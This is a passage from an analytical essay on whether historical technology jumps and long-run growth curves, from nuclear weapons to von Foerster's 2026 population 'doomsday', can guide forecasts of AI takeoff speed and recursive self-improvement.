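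Unlike horses, people can learn new trades, own shares in the companies that replace them, and vote for governments that tax those companies. Some customers will also pay extra for a human teacher or nurse. Leontief's comparison is therefore better evidence about wages than about whether people would have enough to live on, which would depend on who owned the machines and how governments shared out the income.

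The seamstresses fared better than the horses mainly because machines left the seamstresses more work to do. The joint statement makes the same distinction. Its signatories expect that, before strong AGI, people who lose one task to AI will be able to move to another. Strong AGI would by definition also be better than people at moving to new tasks, so the main reason the seamstresses kept their jobs would no longer apply. The long record of displaced workers finding other work is good evidence about AI that does part of a job, but every case in it comes from a time when machines could do only part of what people can do.

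## Sudden jumps in technology and what followed them

Electricity took decades to change factories, but a few technologies have made more than a century's worth of progress in a day. People who expect human-level AI to arrive abruptly often cite such jumps, especially the atomic bomb. Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts searched the history of technology for large jumps and found that they are uncommon but not extremely rare. Some led to decades of further progress, while others led to almost none.

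### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts began with inventions that people suspected of having leapt ahead, such as the printing press and the cotton gin. For each one, the researchers chose a measure, such as pounds of cotton cleaned per person per day, and collected past records. They then compared each new record with the earlier trend. If the trend is a straight line, the calculation is:

jump in years = (new record − old record) / yearly progress − years since the old record

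AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) expresses the size of a sudden jump as the number of years of progress it skips at the previous rate. In its example, a measure has been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, when a new machine takes it to 800. The 200 units equal 100 years of progress. Five of those years have already passed, so the jump is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the same method counts doublings instead of units.

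The size of a technological jump, measured in years of earlier progress, can depend enormously on whether the earlier trend is treated as linear or exponential. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The nuclear weapons of 1945 were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. If the earlier progress was exponential, power doubled every 500 years. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes about 11 doublings, so the jump equals roughly 5,600 years of progress at the earlier rate, though AI Impacts' own figure is about 7,000. If the earlier progress was linear, the jump equals about three million years.

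Nuclear weapons are a huge jump whether the earlier trend is extended as an exponential or as a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever faster and becomes infinite at a fixed date. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, is a less clear case. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the hyperbola that the Royal Navy's largest ships had been following, which becomes infinite in the late 1860s.

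Because of such doubts, the researchers called a jump "robust" only if, in their judgement, the new record lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. For example, two cotton gins from 1747 and 1788 each appear to represent more than a thousand years of progress, but the data from before them are so poor that the jumps may not be real.

AI Impacts examined 38 trends for sudden jumps, measuring each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. Twenty trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 12 had a robust jump of over a century. Ten events caused all the robust jumps of over a century, and some of these events caused jumps in more than one trend.

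The researchers picked trends in which they suspected jumps, so the 12 in 38 is not a base rate for technology in general. AI Impacts calls its results a loose upper bound on how often jumps occur in similar trends. Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. Grace's article gives 37 trends at the start and 38 at the end. It also says the brightness of artificial light grew 90% a year after 1943, while AI Impacts' *Historic trends in technological progress* says 190%. Grace expects many small errors but would be surprised if the list of ten events gained or lost more than three.

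On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump in any year, or about 1% in a decade. Yet such jumps made up about 14% of all progress. The yearly figure is low partly because some records cover thousands of years in which little happened. The 14% is more relevant to whether AI will reach human level in one leap, because it estimates how likely a given level of performance is to fall within a jump. But it is an upper bound and isn't adjusted for anything particular to AI. Neither of the AI trends in the study, chess and image recognition, had a jump of even ten years' progress.

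### How planes overtook ships in one day

For about eighty years, ocean liners gradually cut Atlantic crossing times. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across nonstop in a modified bomber in about 16 hours, averaging roughly four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts measures the jump in how fast a military payload could cross as equal to 351 years of progress at the earlier rate.

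The speed of planes themselves had not jumped in this way. The Wright brothers' Flyer of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, which the fastest liner averaged over a crossing in 1909. Even if the Flyer could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Planes then got faster year after year, but this didn't affect the Atlantic record until one could fly the necessary 1,600 miles. The record then reflected 16 years of progress in speed all at once.

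Anyone who followed the speed and range of planes separately could have predicted the first nonstop transatlantic flight. The *Daily Mail* had offered a prize for it before the First World War, and several crews were ready to compete when the war ended.

Intercontinental missiles were similar. A missile that coasts for most of its flight must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, far faster than any bomber of the 1950s, so the first one had to break the speed record for the crossing by a wide margin. Grace points out that people could have forecast the jump by watching rockets improve faster than planes, although rockets held no Atlantic record until 1957.

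AI could cross a threshold of this kind in reliability. Suppose a job has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the job 37% of the time, while one that is right 99.9% of the time finishes it 90% of the time. An employer might see a useless tool become useful within a year, even though its error rate per step had fallen steadily.

### What the ten jumps led to

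| Event | Jump in years of earlier progress | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser (about 2650 BC) | Over 1,000, in height | Taller pyramids for about a century, then a plateau |
| *Great Eastern* (1858) | About 400, in size | No larger ship for about 40 years |
| First transatlantic telegraph (1858) | 2,085, in message speed | The cable failed after about a month |
| Second transatlantic telegraph (1866) | 1,335, in message speed | Lasting service and more cables |
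| Paris Gun (1918) | 227, in altitude | A German V-2 rocket went about twice as high in 1942 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight (1919) | 351, in speed | Regular passenger flights about 20 years later |
| George Washington Bridge (1931) | Over 100, in span | A longer bridge in 1937 |
| Nuclear weapons (1945) | About 7,000, in energy per weight | Far larger bombs within ten years |
| Intercontinental missile (1957) | About 500, in speed | A lasting place in nuclear arsenals |
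| Ceramic superconductor (1987) | 140, in working temperature | Fast progress for a few years, then little |

Grace noticed that jumps often coincide with a change in the rate of progress. The growth rate changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of these at least one change coincided with a jump. She concludes that further rapid progress is much more likely than usual after a jump, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

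A forecaster cannot tell from her observation how long the fast progress will last. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when they are very cold. Before the jump in 1987, the highest temperature at which one worked had risen by 0.41 degrees a year, and afterwards it rose by 5.7. But at ordinary pressure the record hardly rose for about thirty years after 1993. The official speed record for jet aircraft, which also began to rise much faster in the 1950s, has not changed since 1976.

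The pyramids are the most extreme case. Djoser's was 62.5 metres tall, and within about a century the Egyptians had built one of 146.5 metres. An Egyptian who expected more rapid progress after Djoser would have been right for a lifetime, but nobody built anything taller than the tallest pyramid until Lincoln Cathedral, nearly 4,000 years later. This was partly because a pyramid twice as tall with the same shape needs eight times as much stone, so each further metre took more stone than the last. Pyramids were also commissioned only by kings, for use as tombs.

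Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the steamship *Great Eastern* to carry passengers to the Far East, but that route never had enough traffic. Its owners ran it across the Atlantic instead, where it lost money for years and never filled its holds. When it hit a rock, no dry dock was large enough for the repairs. The Paris Gun, with which Germany shelled Paris from 75 miles away, was also built for a narrow purpose. It carried a small charge, needed new barrels frequently and could hit nothing smaller than a city. Its designers accepted these limits because they wanted to frighten Parisians.

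The transatlantic telegraph also began badly. The cable of 1858 took 16 hours to carry a message of 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. After the cable failed, the public lost confidence, and the American businessman Cyrus Field needed years to raise money for another. Someone judging the technology in 1860 could reasonably have compared it with the *Great Eastern*. But governments and merchants were eager to get news days earlier, and engineers had plenty of room to improve on six words an hour. In 1866 the *Great Eastern* laid a cable that lasted. AI Impacts found no jump between 1840 and 2015 equal to even ten years of progress at the previous rate in how much information people could send over a distance, which suggests that engineers kept finding improvements.

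### Cheap atomic power, supersonic airliners and the Moon

Nuclear fission transformed war, but the electricity it produces has never been close to free. Countries that own nuclear weapons have strong reasons not to fight each other directly. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, which used fission to set off fusion and was about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. That year Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that people's children would have electricity "too cheap to meter", though historians disagree about whether he meant power from fission or fusion. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity has fallen from about 17% in the mid-1990s to about 9%.

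A kilogram of uranium can release more than a million times as much energy as a kilogram of coal or explosive, which raised hopes for both powerful bombs and cheap electricity. Energy per kilogram is nearly all that matters for a bomb that a plane or missile has to carry, but fuel is only part of the cost of running a power station and building it. If fuel makes up 40% of the cost of electricity from coal, free fuel can lower that cost by at most 40%, and only if a nuclear station is as cheap to build as a coal one. Nuclear stations cost much more to build, and in the United States they became more expensive as safety rules tightened and projects took longer.

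AI Impacts found that even the bombs were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same amount of destruction. This fits a pattern across the study. Single features of products, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun, averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more per trend, while all other measures averaged 0.7. The three measures of a technology's overall value had no such jumps, although that value was hard to measure. A forecaster who reads about a jump should therefore ask whether it is in a single feature or in the technology's value to the people who pay for it.

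Supersonic airliners also brought a sudden jump in one feature, speed. Concorde, which began carrying passengers in 1976, flew from London to New York in about three and a half hours, half the usual time. Airlines had taken options on more than 70, but only Air France and British Airways flew it, with 14 planes between them, and they retired it in 2003. It burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet, and because of its sonic boom it could not fly at full speed over most land. It also shortened the whole journey by less than half. If a traveller spent four hours getting to, through and from the airports, Concorde cut the total by about a third, from 11 hours to seven and a half.

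Crewed spaceflight advanced quickly and then stalled. Twelve years after the first satellite, two Americans walked on the Moon. Within weeks the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun presented a plan to land people on Mars in 1982. Nobody has walked on the Moon since December 1972, and astronauts then stayed close to the Earth for more than fifty years. Apollo's only customer was the US government, which wanted to reach the Moon before the Soviet Union and lost interest once it had succeeded. Each launch also destroyed its rocket, so costs fell little with practice. Launches became much cheaper in the 2010s, when SpaceX began to reuse its boosters, and most of the new demand came from satellites.

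The telegraph had customers who kept paying, falling costs and a method far from its limits. Spaceflight also had room for improvement, but that was not enough without cheaper launches or another customer. Hindsight makes these explanations suspiciously easy to find, but some of the evidence was available at the time. Brunel could have counted the travellers to the Far East, and airlines knew about Concorde's fuel use and noise before it entered passenger service. By the same tests, today's AI looks more like the telegraph than like Apollo, since it has paying customers and the price of a given level of performance has fallen quickly. It is still unclear how far current methods are from their limits.

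### Whether people saw the jumps coming

In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Another physicist, Leo Szilard, read a report of the speech and soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases particles that split others. In 1939 Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility", but three years later he produced the first one in Chicago. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but the two of them flew in 1903.

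These stories support Yudkowsky's argument in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, which his institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced in its *October 2017 Newsletter*. He cites a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were completing a questionnaire. Five of the eight groups of three students did not react. In later versions, students reported the smoke 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when beside two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky concludes that people fear looking foolish more than they doubt the danger. He argues that smoke is better evidence of fire than an alarm is, but an alarm lets everyone know that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

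He expects nothing to play this role for AGI. People can explain away each new achievement by saying that the task was easier than it looked. The few people who know most also build the technology, while everyone else judges how far off it is by what they themselves know. When people say a technology is fifty years away, they often mean only that they can't see how to build it, and they can feel that way whether it is fifty years away or two. Researchers also tend to judge the remaining work by how hard it is with current tools.

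Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom thought AGI very distant, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One answer was a score of 80 to 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to. The best score was then between 50 and 60%, and within months a system had reached about 70%. Programs reached 90% in 2019, so the forecast seems to have held for its two years, but only narrowly. Yudkowsky thought the silence was telling, because people who are sure about the next thirty years should find it easy to say what will not happen in the next two.

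Grace (2021) replied that people often ignore real fire alarms. She argued that societies usually respond to danger without one, as evidence builds up and some people risk embarrassment by speaking early. If she is right, the lack of a fire alarm for AGI matters much less.

Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting*, raised a different objection, that each of the historical cases used by Yudkowsky and the philosopher Toby Ord is less clear than it first appears. Rutherford may have been playing down a dangerous idea. Ord also notes, in a passage Aird quotes, that Rutherford's confidence annoyed Szilard into looking for a way to prove him wrong. When a colleague asked Fermi what he meant by "remote", he said ten per cent, and events with that probability do sometimes happen. Wright's remark was private, and the evidence for it is his own recollection seven years later.

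Aird was more worried about how people had found the examples. If experts had made 10,000 forecasts about technology and 99% had been right, 100 would still have been wrong, and a writer could easily find four of those. The four stories show that confident experts can be badly wrong, but not that they usually are.

Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that Fermi's forecast of ten per cent still meant he thought a chain reaction was probably impossible, three years before he produced one. Daniel Kokotajlo argued that even hand-picked cases are informative if they come from a small enough set. If history contains only about 100 technological advances as important as flight and the bomb, then at least 2% of them took nearly everyone by surprise.

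Kokotajlo also suggested using AI Impacts' jumps as a fairer sample, since the researchers had not chosen them for being surprising. At least five of the ten were publicly known projects before they succeeded: both telegraph cables, the *Great Eastern*, the George Washington Bridge and the Atlantic flight. People knew about the attempts but could not have known which would work. Germany kept the Paris Gun secret, and the United States did the same with the bomb. The superconductor surprised even specialists, because physicists thought their best theory ruled out superconductivity at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero, and the new material worked above 90.

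Fission also shows that people can foresee a technology without knowing when it will arrive. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel that Szilard had read. Once physicists discovered fission at the end of 1938, they could use the masses of the atoms to calculate roughly how much energy it would release. Data on earlier explosives would not have helped them. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted mostly by Szilard, that warned President Roosevelt of a possible bomb. Most people learned of the bomb six years later from reports about Hiroshima.

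### Christiano and Yudkowsky on what this means for AI

The AI-safety researcher Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky draw opposite conclusions from this history. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the dispute to Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Robin Hanson. Hanson expected AI to develop gradually, as in the Industrial Revolution, with each invention preparing the way for the next.

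In a 2018 essay, Christiano proposed a test: whether the world's output will double over a four-year period before it doubles in any single year. He expects that it will. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, whereas at the present rate of around 3% it takes 23 years. So even his "slow" version would be the fastest growth in history. He has put the chance of the faster version at about 30%.

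He argues that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already very valuable. If a company could take over the world with a system that cost a certain amount, it could have transformed the economy six months earlier for half as much, and somebody would have done so for the profit. Because developers are trying to make AI useful, its usefulness should rise without large jumps.

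In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of their exchanges, Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse AI will come before a powerful one, but denies that its effects will be only slightly smaller. His examples are the Wrights' prototypes, which came before the Flyer but did not fly 80% as well, and chimpanzees, which have nearly all the biological equipment behind human intelligence but have not got 10% of the way to the Moon. Christiano answers that engineers are trying to make useful machines, whereas evolution did not select animals for usefulness. Yudkowsky replies that a small change in design during evolution still made a brain good at almost everything, so such changes exist for engineers to find.

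Yudkowsky's best example is Fermi's reactor. A nuclear chain reaction grows or shrinks depending on how many more atoms each splitting atom causes to split, on average. If that number is 0.999, the reaction shrinks to about one part in 22,000 after 10,000 rounds, while at 1.001 it grows about 22,000-fold. A tiny difference in the reactor's design therefore determines whether the reaction dies out or grows. Yudkowsky expects self-improving AI to have a similar threshold.

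Fermi's reactor also supports Christiano's view. Fermi's team approached the threshold in careful steps, calculating how close they were, and the reactor produced about half a watt that day. A bomb took nearly three more years and a project costing about $23 billion in today's money. In a later discussion with Ngo and colleagues, Christiano argues similarly that the Flyer had to become much better before it mattered, and that by then aviation was more like an ordinary industry. He thinks so few people were working on the invention partly because it was worth little at first.

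AI Impacts' results favour Christiano a little, since jumps were much rarer in measures other than product features. But Christiano's case depends heavily on whether jumps become less likely when more people are trying to improve something, which Grace lists as an open question. The Manhattan Project shows that money does not always make progress smooth, since the sudden increase in spending was one cause of the jump.

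*Uncontrollable Super Powerful Explosives* describes an imaginary debate between gradualists and catastrophists before nuclear weapons existed. Its lesson is to judge their arguments by what they knew at the time. A gradualist with a thousand years of data on explosives would have had a reasonable case but been wrong. Someone who predicted a sudden superweapon in 1900, without knowing about fission, would have been right mostly by luck.

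Secrecy could make AI progress look sudden to the public, much as Yudkowsky expects, even if the engineering advances gradually, as Christiano expects. Kokotajlo expects AI research to be closed by the time the most dramatic advances come. If a company uses its best systems only internally, its staff could see steady improvement while everyone else sees a jump when a system is released.

Economic growth may not give much warning either. Yudkowsky expects regulation and slow adoption to keep output near its usual path until AI is powerful enough to bypass them, so several more years of ordinary growth would not count against his view. They would count against Christiano's only if AI were by then close to transforming the economy. Anyone who expects the world's output to double within a single year by the end of 2028 is much nearer to Yudkowsky's view, because that leaves almost no time for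 the slower doubling Christiano expects first.

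## The argument that advanced AI breaks with all precedent

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about which past cases resemble AI, but both argue from past cases. Other people think no past case will do, because every earlier technology depended on people to improve it. Their argument has four steps:

1. Past technologies were tools, and people did the work of improving them.
2. AI systems could take over the work of improving AI.
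3. The speed of progress would then depend on the number, speed and ability of those systems.
4. Past rates of progress come from a time when people did the work, so they would no longer be a guide.

This argument is better than just calling AI unprecedented, because it names a cause that people can look for. But it supports conclusions only about the rate of progress, and its first step is exaggerated. Tools have long helped people make better tools. Machinists used lathes to cut parts for more accurate lathes, and engineers have used computers for decades to design new chips. The loop between computers and chips produced steady doubling rather than an explosion, partly because each generation was harder to design than the last. AI would be different if it replaced the engineers instead of helping them, but even then each improvement might be harder to find than the one before.

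### From Good to Vinge and after

Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design even better machines. An intelligence explosion would follow, and people would never need to invent anything else. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build such a machine in the twentieth century. He also thought human survival depended on building one early.

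The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) took the idea further in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a talk at a symposium sponsored by NASA. He used "singularity" for the point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules," and compared AI with the arrival of human beings. Animals adapt little faster than natural selection allows, but people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying things out in their heads. He expected machines to run such mental experiments much faster still.

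A critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years, so Vinge was more specific and said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He also argued that nobody could prevent the singularity, because every advance in automation gives companies and armies too great an advantage over their rivals to give up. Vinge therefore used a trend line, an analogy with evolution and a generalisation about human competition to predict an event after which old models would be useless. This is consistent if the old models hold until the event, but it requires history to be a good guide for several decades.

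Vinge also wrote that if the singularity were not coming, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. Clock speeds did level off in the mid-2000s, but for a different reason, and transistor counts kept rising. Anyone who applied Vinge's test to clock speeds and concluded that AI was about to stall would have been wrong.

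More recent versions of this argument are often overstated. Mint's opinion piece *The end of history as a guide* calls AI a sharp break with the past, citing falling error rates and systems that rewrite their own code. But falling error rates are a trend, which is a reason to trust recent history. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) consider it shaky to use the past as evidence that AI is safe. Yet they also argue that people a generation ago would have thought many of today's AI systems impossible, which is itself an argument from the past. Frances's essay has the same problem.

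The scenario *AI 2027* presents a more useful version of the argument, in which progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. This version does not require a machine that surpasses people at everything, so if it is right, evidence of the speed-up should appear before human-level AI arrives.

### Popper's argument about future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a different reason for doubting that history can guide forecasts. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he attacked theories, such as Marxism, that claim to have found laws of historical development. In *Can we predict the future course of history?*, naimisha_forest sets out the argument from the book's preface. Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that because nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow, nobody can predict the course of history.

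Popper defends the second premise by arguing that we "cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow." To understand in 1957 exactly how the internet would work, someone would already have needed the knowledge that others gained later. Popper also claimed to have a formal proof that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. If he was right, even a superintelligent AI could not foresee its own discoveries.

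Popper's argument applies to every period in which knowledge grows, so it can't show that AI is a special case. If it is right, the future was just as unpredictable in 1800. AI might make the problem worse by speeding up discovery, because more of what happens in the next ten years would then depend on things nobody knows yet. But Good's forecast of an intelligence explosion is a prediction about the growth of knowledge, so anyone who accepts Popper's argument should doubt that forecast too.

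People can also predict what a technology will do without knowing how it will work. In 1975 Gordon Moore did not know how engineers would make the chips of 1995, but his doubling time gave a good idea of how many transistors they would hold. Popper would have called this a trend, not a law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that in his view a trend depends on conditions that may change, so it cannot support an unconditional prediction. Astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system is isolated and its motions repeat, which is not true of human society.

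Popper conceded that social scientists can test their theories by predicting that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. His argument rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge may influence them. By this standard, "AGI will arrive in 2031" is a prophecy. A forecast that progress will slow if companies stop increasing their spending on computing power is much closer to what he allowed, because it states a condition that people can check.

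### The population curve that ended on 13 November 2026

Some people who expect a break argue that history supports their view. They say that economic growth has been speeding up for thousands of years, and that the steady growth of the past two centuries is the exception. *A note on historical economic growth* describes the feedback loop they have in mind, in which more ideas lead to more output, which supports more people, who have more ideas.

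In the simplest model of this loop, a quantity *y*, such as world population, grows according to:

d*y*/d*t* = *k* × *y*^(1+*ε*)

Dividing by *y* gives the growth rate, *k* × *y*^*ε*. If *ε* is 0, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If *ε* is above 0, the rate rises as *y* grows. Solving the equation from a starting value *y*₀ gives:

*y*^(−*ε*) = *y*₀^(−*ε*) − *k* × *ε* × *t*

The right-hand side falls steadily and reaches zero when *t* = 1/(*k* × *ε* × *y*₀^*ε*), at which point *y* is infinite. Since *k* × *y*₀^*ε* is the initial growth rate, this time equals 1/(*ε* × the initial growth rate). If growth starts at 2% a year and *ε* is 1, *y* becomes infinite after 50 years. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into those 50 years.

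In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a curve of this kind in *Science*. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that the three researchers used 24 estimates of world population covering about 2,000 years. They argued that human populations can grow faster than exponentially because people communicate and cooperate. Their curve became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Yakovenko's *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) explains that the exact day was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday.

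Von Foerster's best fit had *ε* very close to 1, so the formula gives a population of about 180 billion divided by the number of years left. The table compares the formula's results with rounded estimates of actual population.

| Start of | Years left | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 66.9 | 2.7 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1980 | 46.9 | 3.8 billion | 4.4 billion |
| 2000 | 26.9 | 6.7 billion | 6.1 billion |
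| 2020 | 6.9 | 26 billion | 7.8 billion |

UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster* cites the historian Alan MacEachern, who found von Foerster's population curve more accurate than most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s. Population began to fall below the curve in about 1993.

The growth rate had diverged from the curve much earlier. On a curve of this kind with *ε* equal to 1, the growth rate is 1 divided by the years left, so it would have had to rise from 1.5% in 1960 to 3.7% in 2000 and 14.5% in 2020. No human population could grow by 14.5% a year through births. The actual rate peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and is now below 1%.

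Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains what von Foerster's team had missed. Population had grown so quickly because better medicine, hygiene and food supplies kept more children alive, not because parents were having more. As fewer children died, families became smaller, especially once people moved to cities and could get contraception. More output therefore no longer led to more people, which broke the feedback loop. A demographer in 1960 who knew that birth rates were falling in richer countries had a reason to distrust the curve, though the curve itself did not show it.

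Von Foerster probably didn't believe the forecast. He wrote that population would approach infinity if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years, which is a conditional prediction of the kind Popper accepted. Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* reports that he wanted governments to keep population stable, for example by heavily taxing families with more than two children. It also quotes the economist Javier Birchenall, who thinks the mathematics was sound and the mistake was to treat temporary demographic changes as universal laws.

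Yakovenko refitted the data and found that the hyperbola works only from about 1700. Before then, population followed a slower curve, which would have led to about 0.8 billion people today, a tenth of the actual number. So the best-known example of a single law of human growth needs at least two curves. He then fitted a third, which peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030. In his data, the population was 8.06 billion in 2023, and it was growing by about 70 million a year, so growth would have to slow sharply almost at once. The United Nations expects a peak of 10.3 billion in 2084.

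### Two models of economic growth

The same approach works for total world output, but the measurements are worse. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a version of the hyperbolic model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. He added random shocks, so that an epidemic, for example, could delay an invention by centuries. His best estimate of *ε* was 0.55. Most past values fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions, which is a close fit. The model's median prediction for the year in which output becomes infinite was 2047.

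If the model is right, the probability that output never becomes infinite is only about 10^(−69). Roodman knows that infinite output is physically impossible and takes the result as a warning that the world economy may be less stable than it looks. Output could grow enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse if growth destroyed something essential, such as natural resources.

He also argues that steady growth is harder to explain than acceleration. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820. Some economists consider population growth the ultimate source of steady economic growth, but population growth has fallen to a quarter of its rate in the 1820s. Standard economic models produce steady growth only if economists assume it.

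But the world economy seems to have left Roodman's curve too. Without the random shocks, the growth rate on such a curve is 1/(*ε* × the years left before output becomes infinite). The curve reaches that point in 2047, 21 years from now, so output should already be growing by nearly 9% a year. The actual rate is about 3%, down from nearly 5% between 1950 and 1973. If the same acceleration resumed from 3%, output would become infinite in about 61 years instead of 21.

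The likely cause is that richer societies stopped having more children, which also ended von Foerster's curve. AI could repair the feedback loop, because companies could spend their profits on chips that run additional AI researchers. A child takes more than twenty years to become a scientist, whereas an engineer can copy a program in minutes if there are chips to run it on. This is the best argument from long-run history for a break. In this view AI would restore an older pattern, but only if AI systems can do the work of the missing people.

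In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Robin Hanson (2000) divides the past two million years into periods of hunting, farming and industry. Growth was roughly exponential within each period and about a hundred times faster than in the one before. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, so another hundredfold speedup would cut the doubling time to about ten weeks. Hanson's own estimate for the next period is even shorter, with output doubling in a matter of days, though he says the data are only weak evidence for this. Three periods give just two ratios between growth rates, and the model does not explain what would cause the next change.

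### Garfinkel's criticism of the ancient data

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, tested and rejected the claim that, for most of history, the economy's growth rate rose in proportion to its size. Nobody counted the world's population or output in 5000 BC, so a smooth ancient curve may reflect the assumptions of the scholars who made the estimates. The data are too poor to show whether, before the Industrial Revolution, growth was speeding up much. If it was not, a single acceleration in the last few centuries could make a hyperbola fit the whole record.

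He also doubted that one equation with a few fixed parameters could describe ten thousand years that look "really complex and heterogeneous". In the comments under *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, he listed alternatives. Growth might have consisted of three exponentials, as Hanson thinks, or of three S-shaped curves, each slowing until a breakthrough started the next. Of these alternatives, he found it most likely that each era was a mess with a rough upper limit on the speed of growth.

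Roodman replied in the same discussion that Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim. A growth rate proportional to the size of the economy means that *ε* equals 1, but any value above 0 eventually leads to infinity. The mathematical point is fair, but it doesn't make the ancient data any better. Roodman accepted that growth may have come in episodes. When he fitted his model only to data up to 1700, it gave about a one-in-ten chance of output in 1820 being as high as it actually was. He thought the best part of Garfinkel's paper was the radiocarbon evidence that growth accelerated separately in different regions as each took up farming. He also gave significant weight to the possibility that all such episodes are behind us.

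Another commenter explained how smooth growth can look like a jump. Suppose an automated sector makes up 0.1% of the economy and doubles every year while the rest does not grow. In the first year it adds 0.1% to output, which nobody would notice. After seven years it makes up about 11% of the economy and adds 11% a year to output. Only the sector's size has changed, so a forecaster who had measured it separately would have had years of warning.

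Some economists think productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) grows by a similar amount each year rather than exponentially. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds strong evidence for this. If an index starts at 100 and rises by 2 a year, it grows by 2% at first but by only 1% once it reaches 200. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that the yearly amount itself increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. On this account, productivity growth gives little support to a curve heading for infinity, but AI could change the pace again.

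### Whether AI research is feeding on itself

Good assumed that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky treats this as a question about the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", or how much more ability a system gains by using its current ability to improve itself.

An example shows why the returns to research matter. Suppose AI does all AI research, each doubling of its capability doubles the speed of that research, and each new doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 9 (12 × 1.5/2), the third takes 6.75, and an infinite number of doublings would take 48 months in total. But if each doubling takes 2.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes 15 months and the third nearly 19. Progress then slows even though AI does all the research and keeps getting faster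 at it.

An intelligence explosion therefore requires research to speed up repeatedly, each time by more than it gets harder. A single speed-up does not show this. The best evidence of a speed-up so far is METR's finding at Anthropic. If AI use caused about 80% of the 1.9-fold acceleration there, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This effect is large, but it would also fit a one-time gain from coding agents, after which progress continues at a new constant rate. Researchers would need to see the pace rise several more times to distinguish such a gain from an intelligence explosion.

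Progress across the industry looks steadier, as we would expect if Naam is right that Anthropic was largely catching up with its rivals. But a steady line on Epoch AI's index does not prove that AI's contribution is small. Research may have become harder while AI made researchers more productive, and the two effects could have cancelled out.

The bottleneck formula from the comparison with electricity also applies here. If AI does part of the research instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, AI must do at least 42% of the original work to make the whole process 1.7 times as fast, and at least 90% to make it ten times as fast. The last tasks to be automated may be the ones that need the most judgement, such as deciding which experiments are worth running. The models failed to design useful evaluations in METR's November tests, which suggests that they are still poor at this kind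 of work.

Computing power is another bottleneck, because researchers have to test their ideas by training models. Ten times as many AI researchers sharing the same chips would each have a tenth as much computing power for experiments. They could not simply run ten times as many experiments, though they could choose better ones or find ones that need less computing power.

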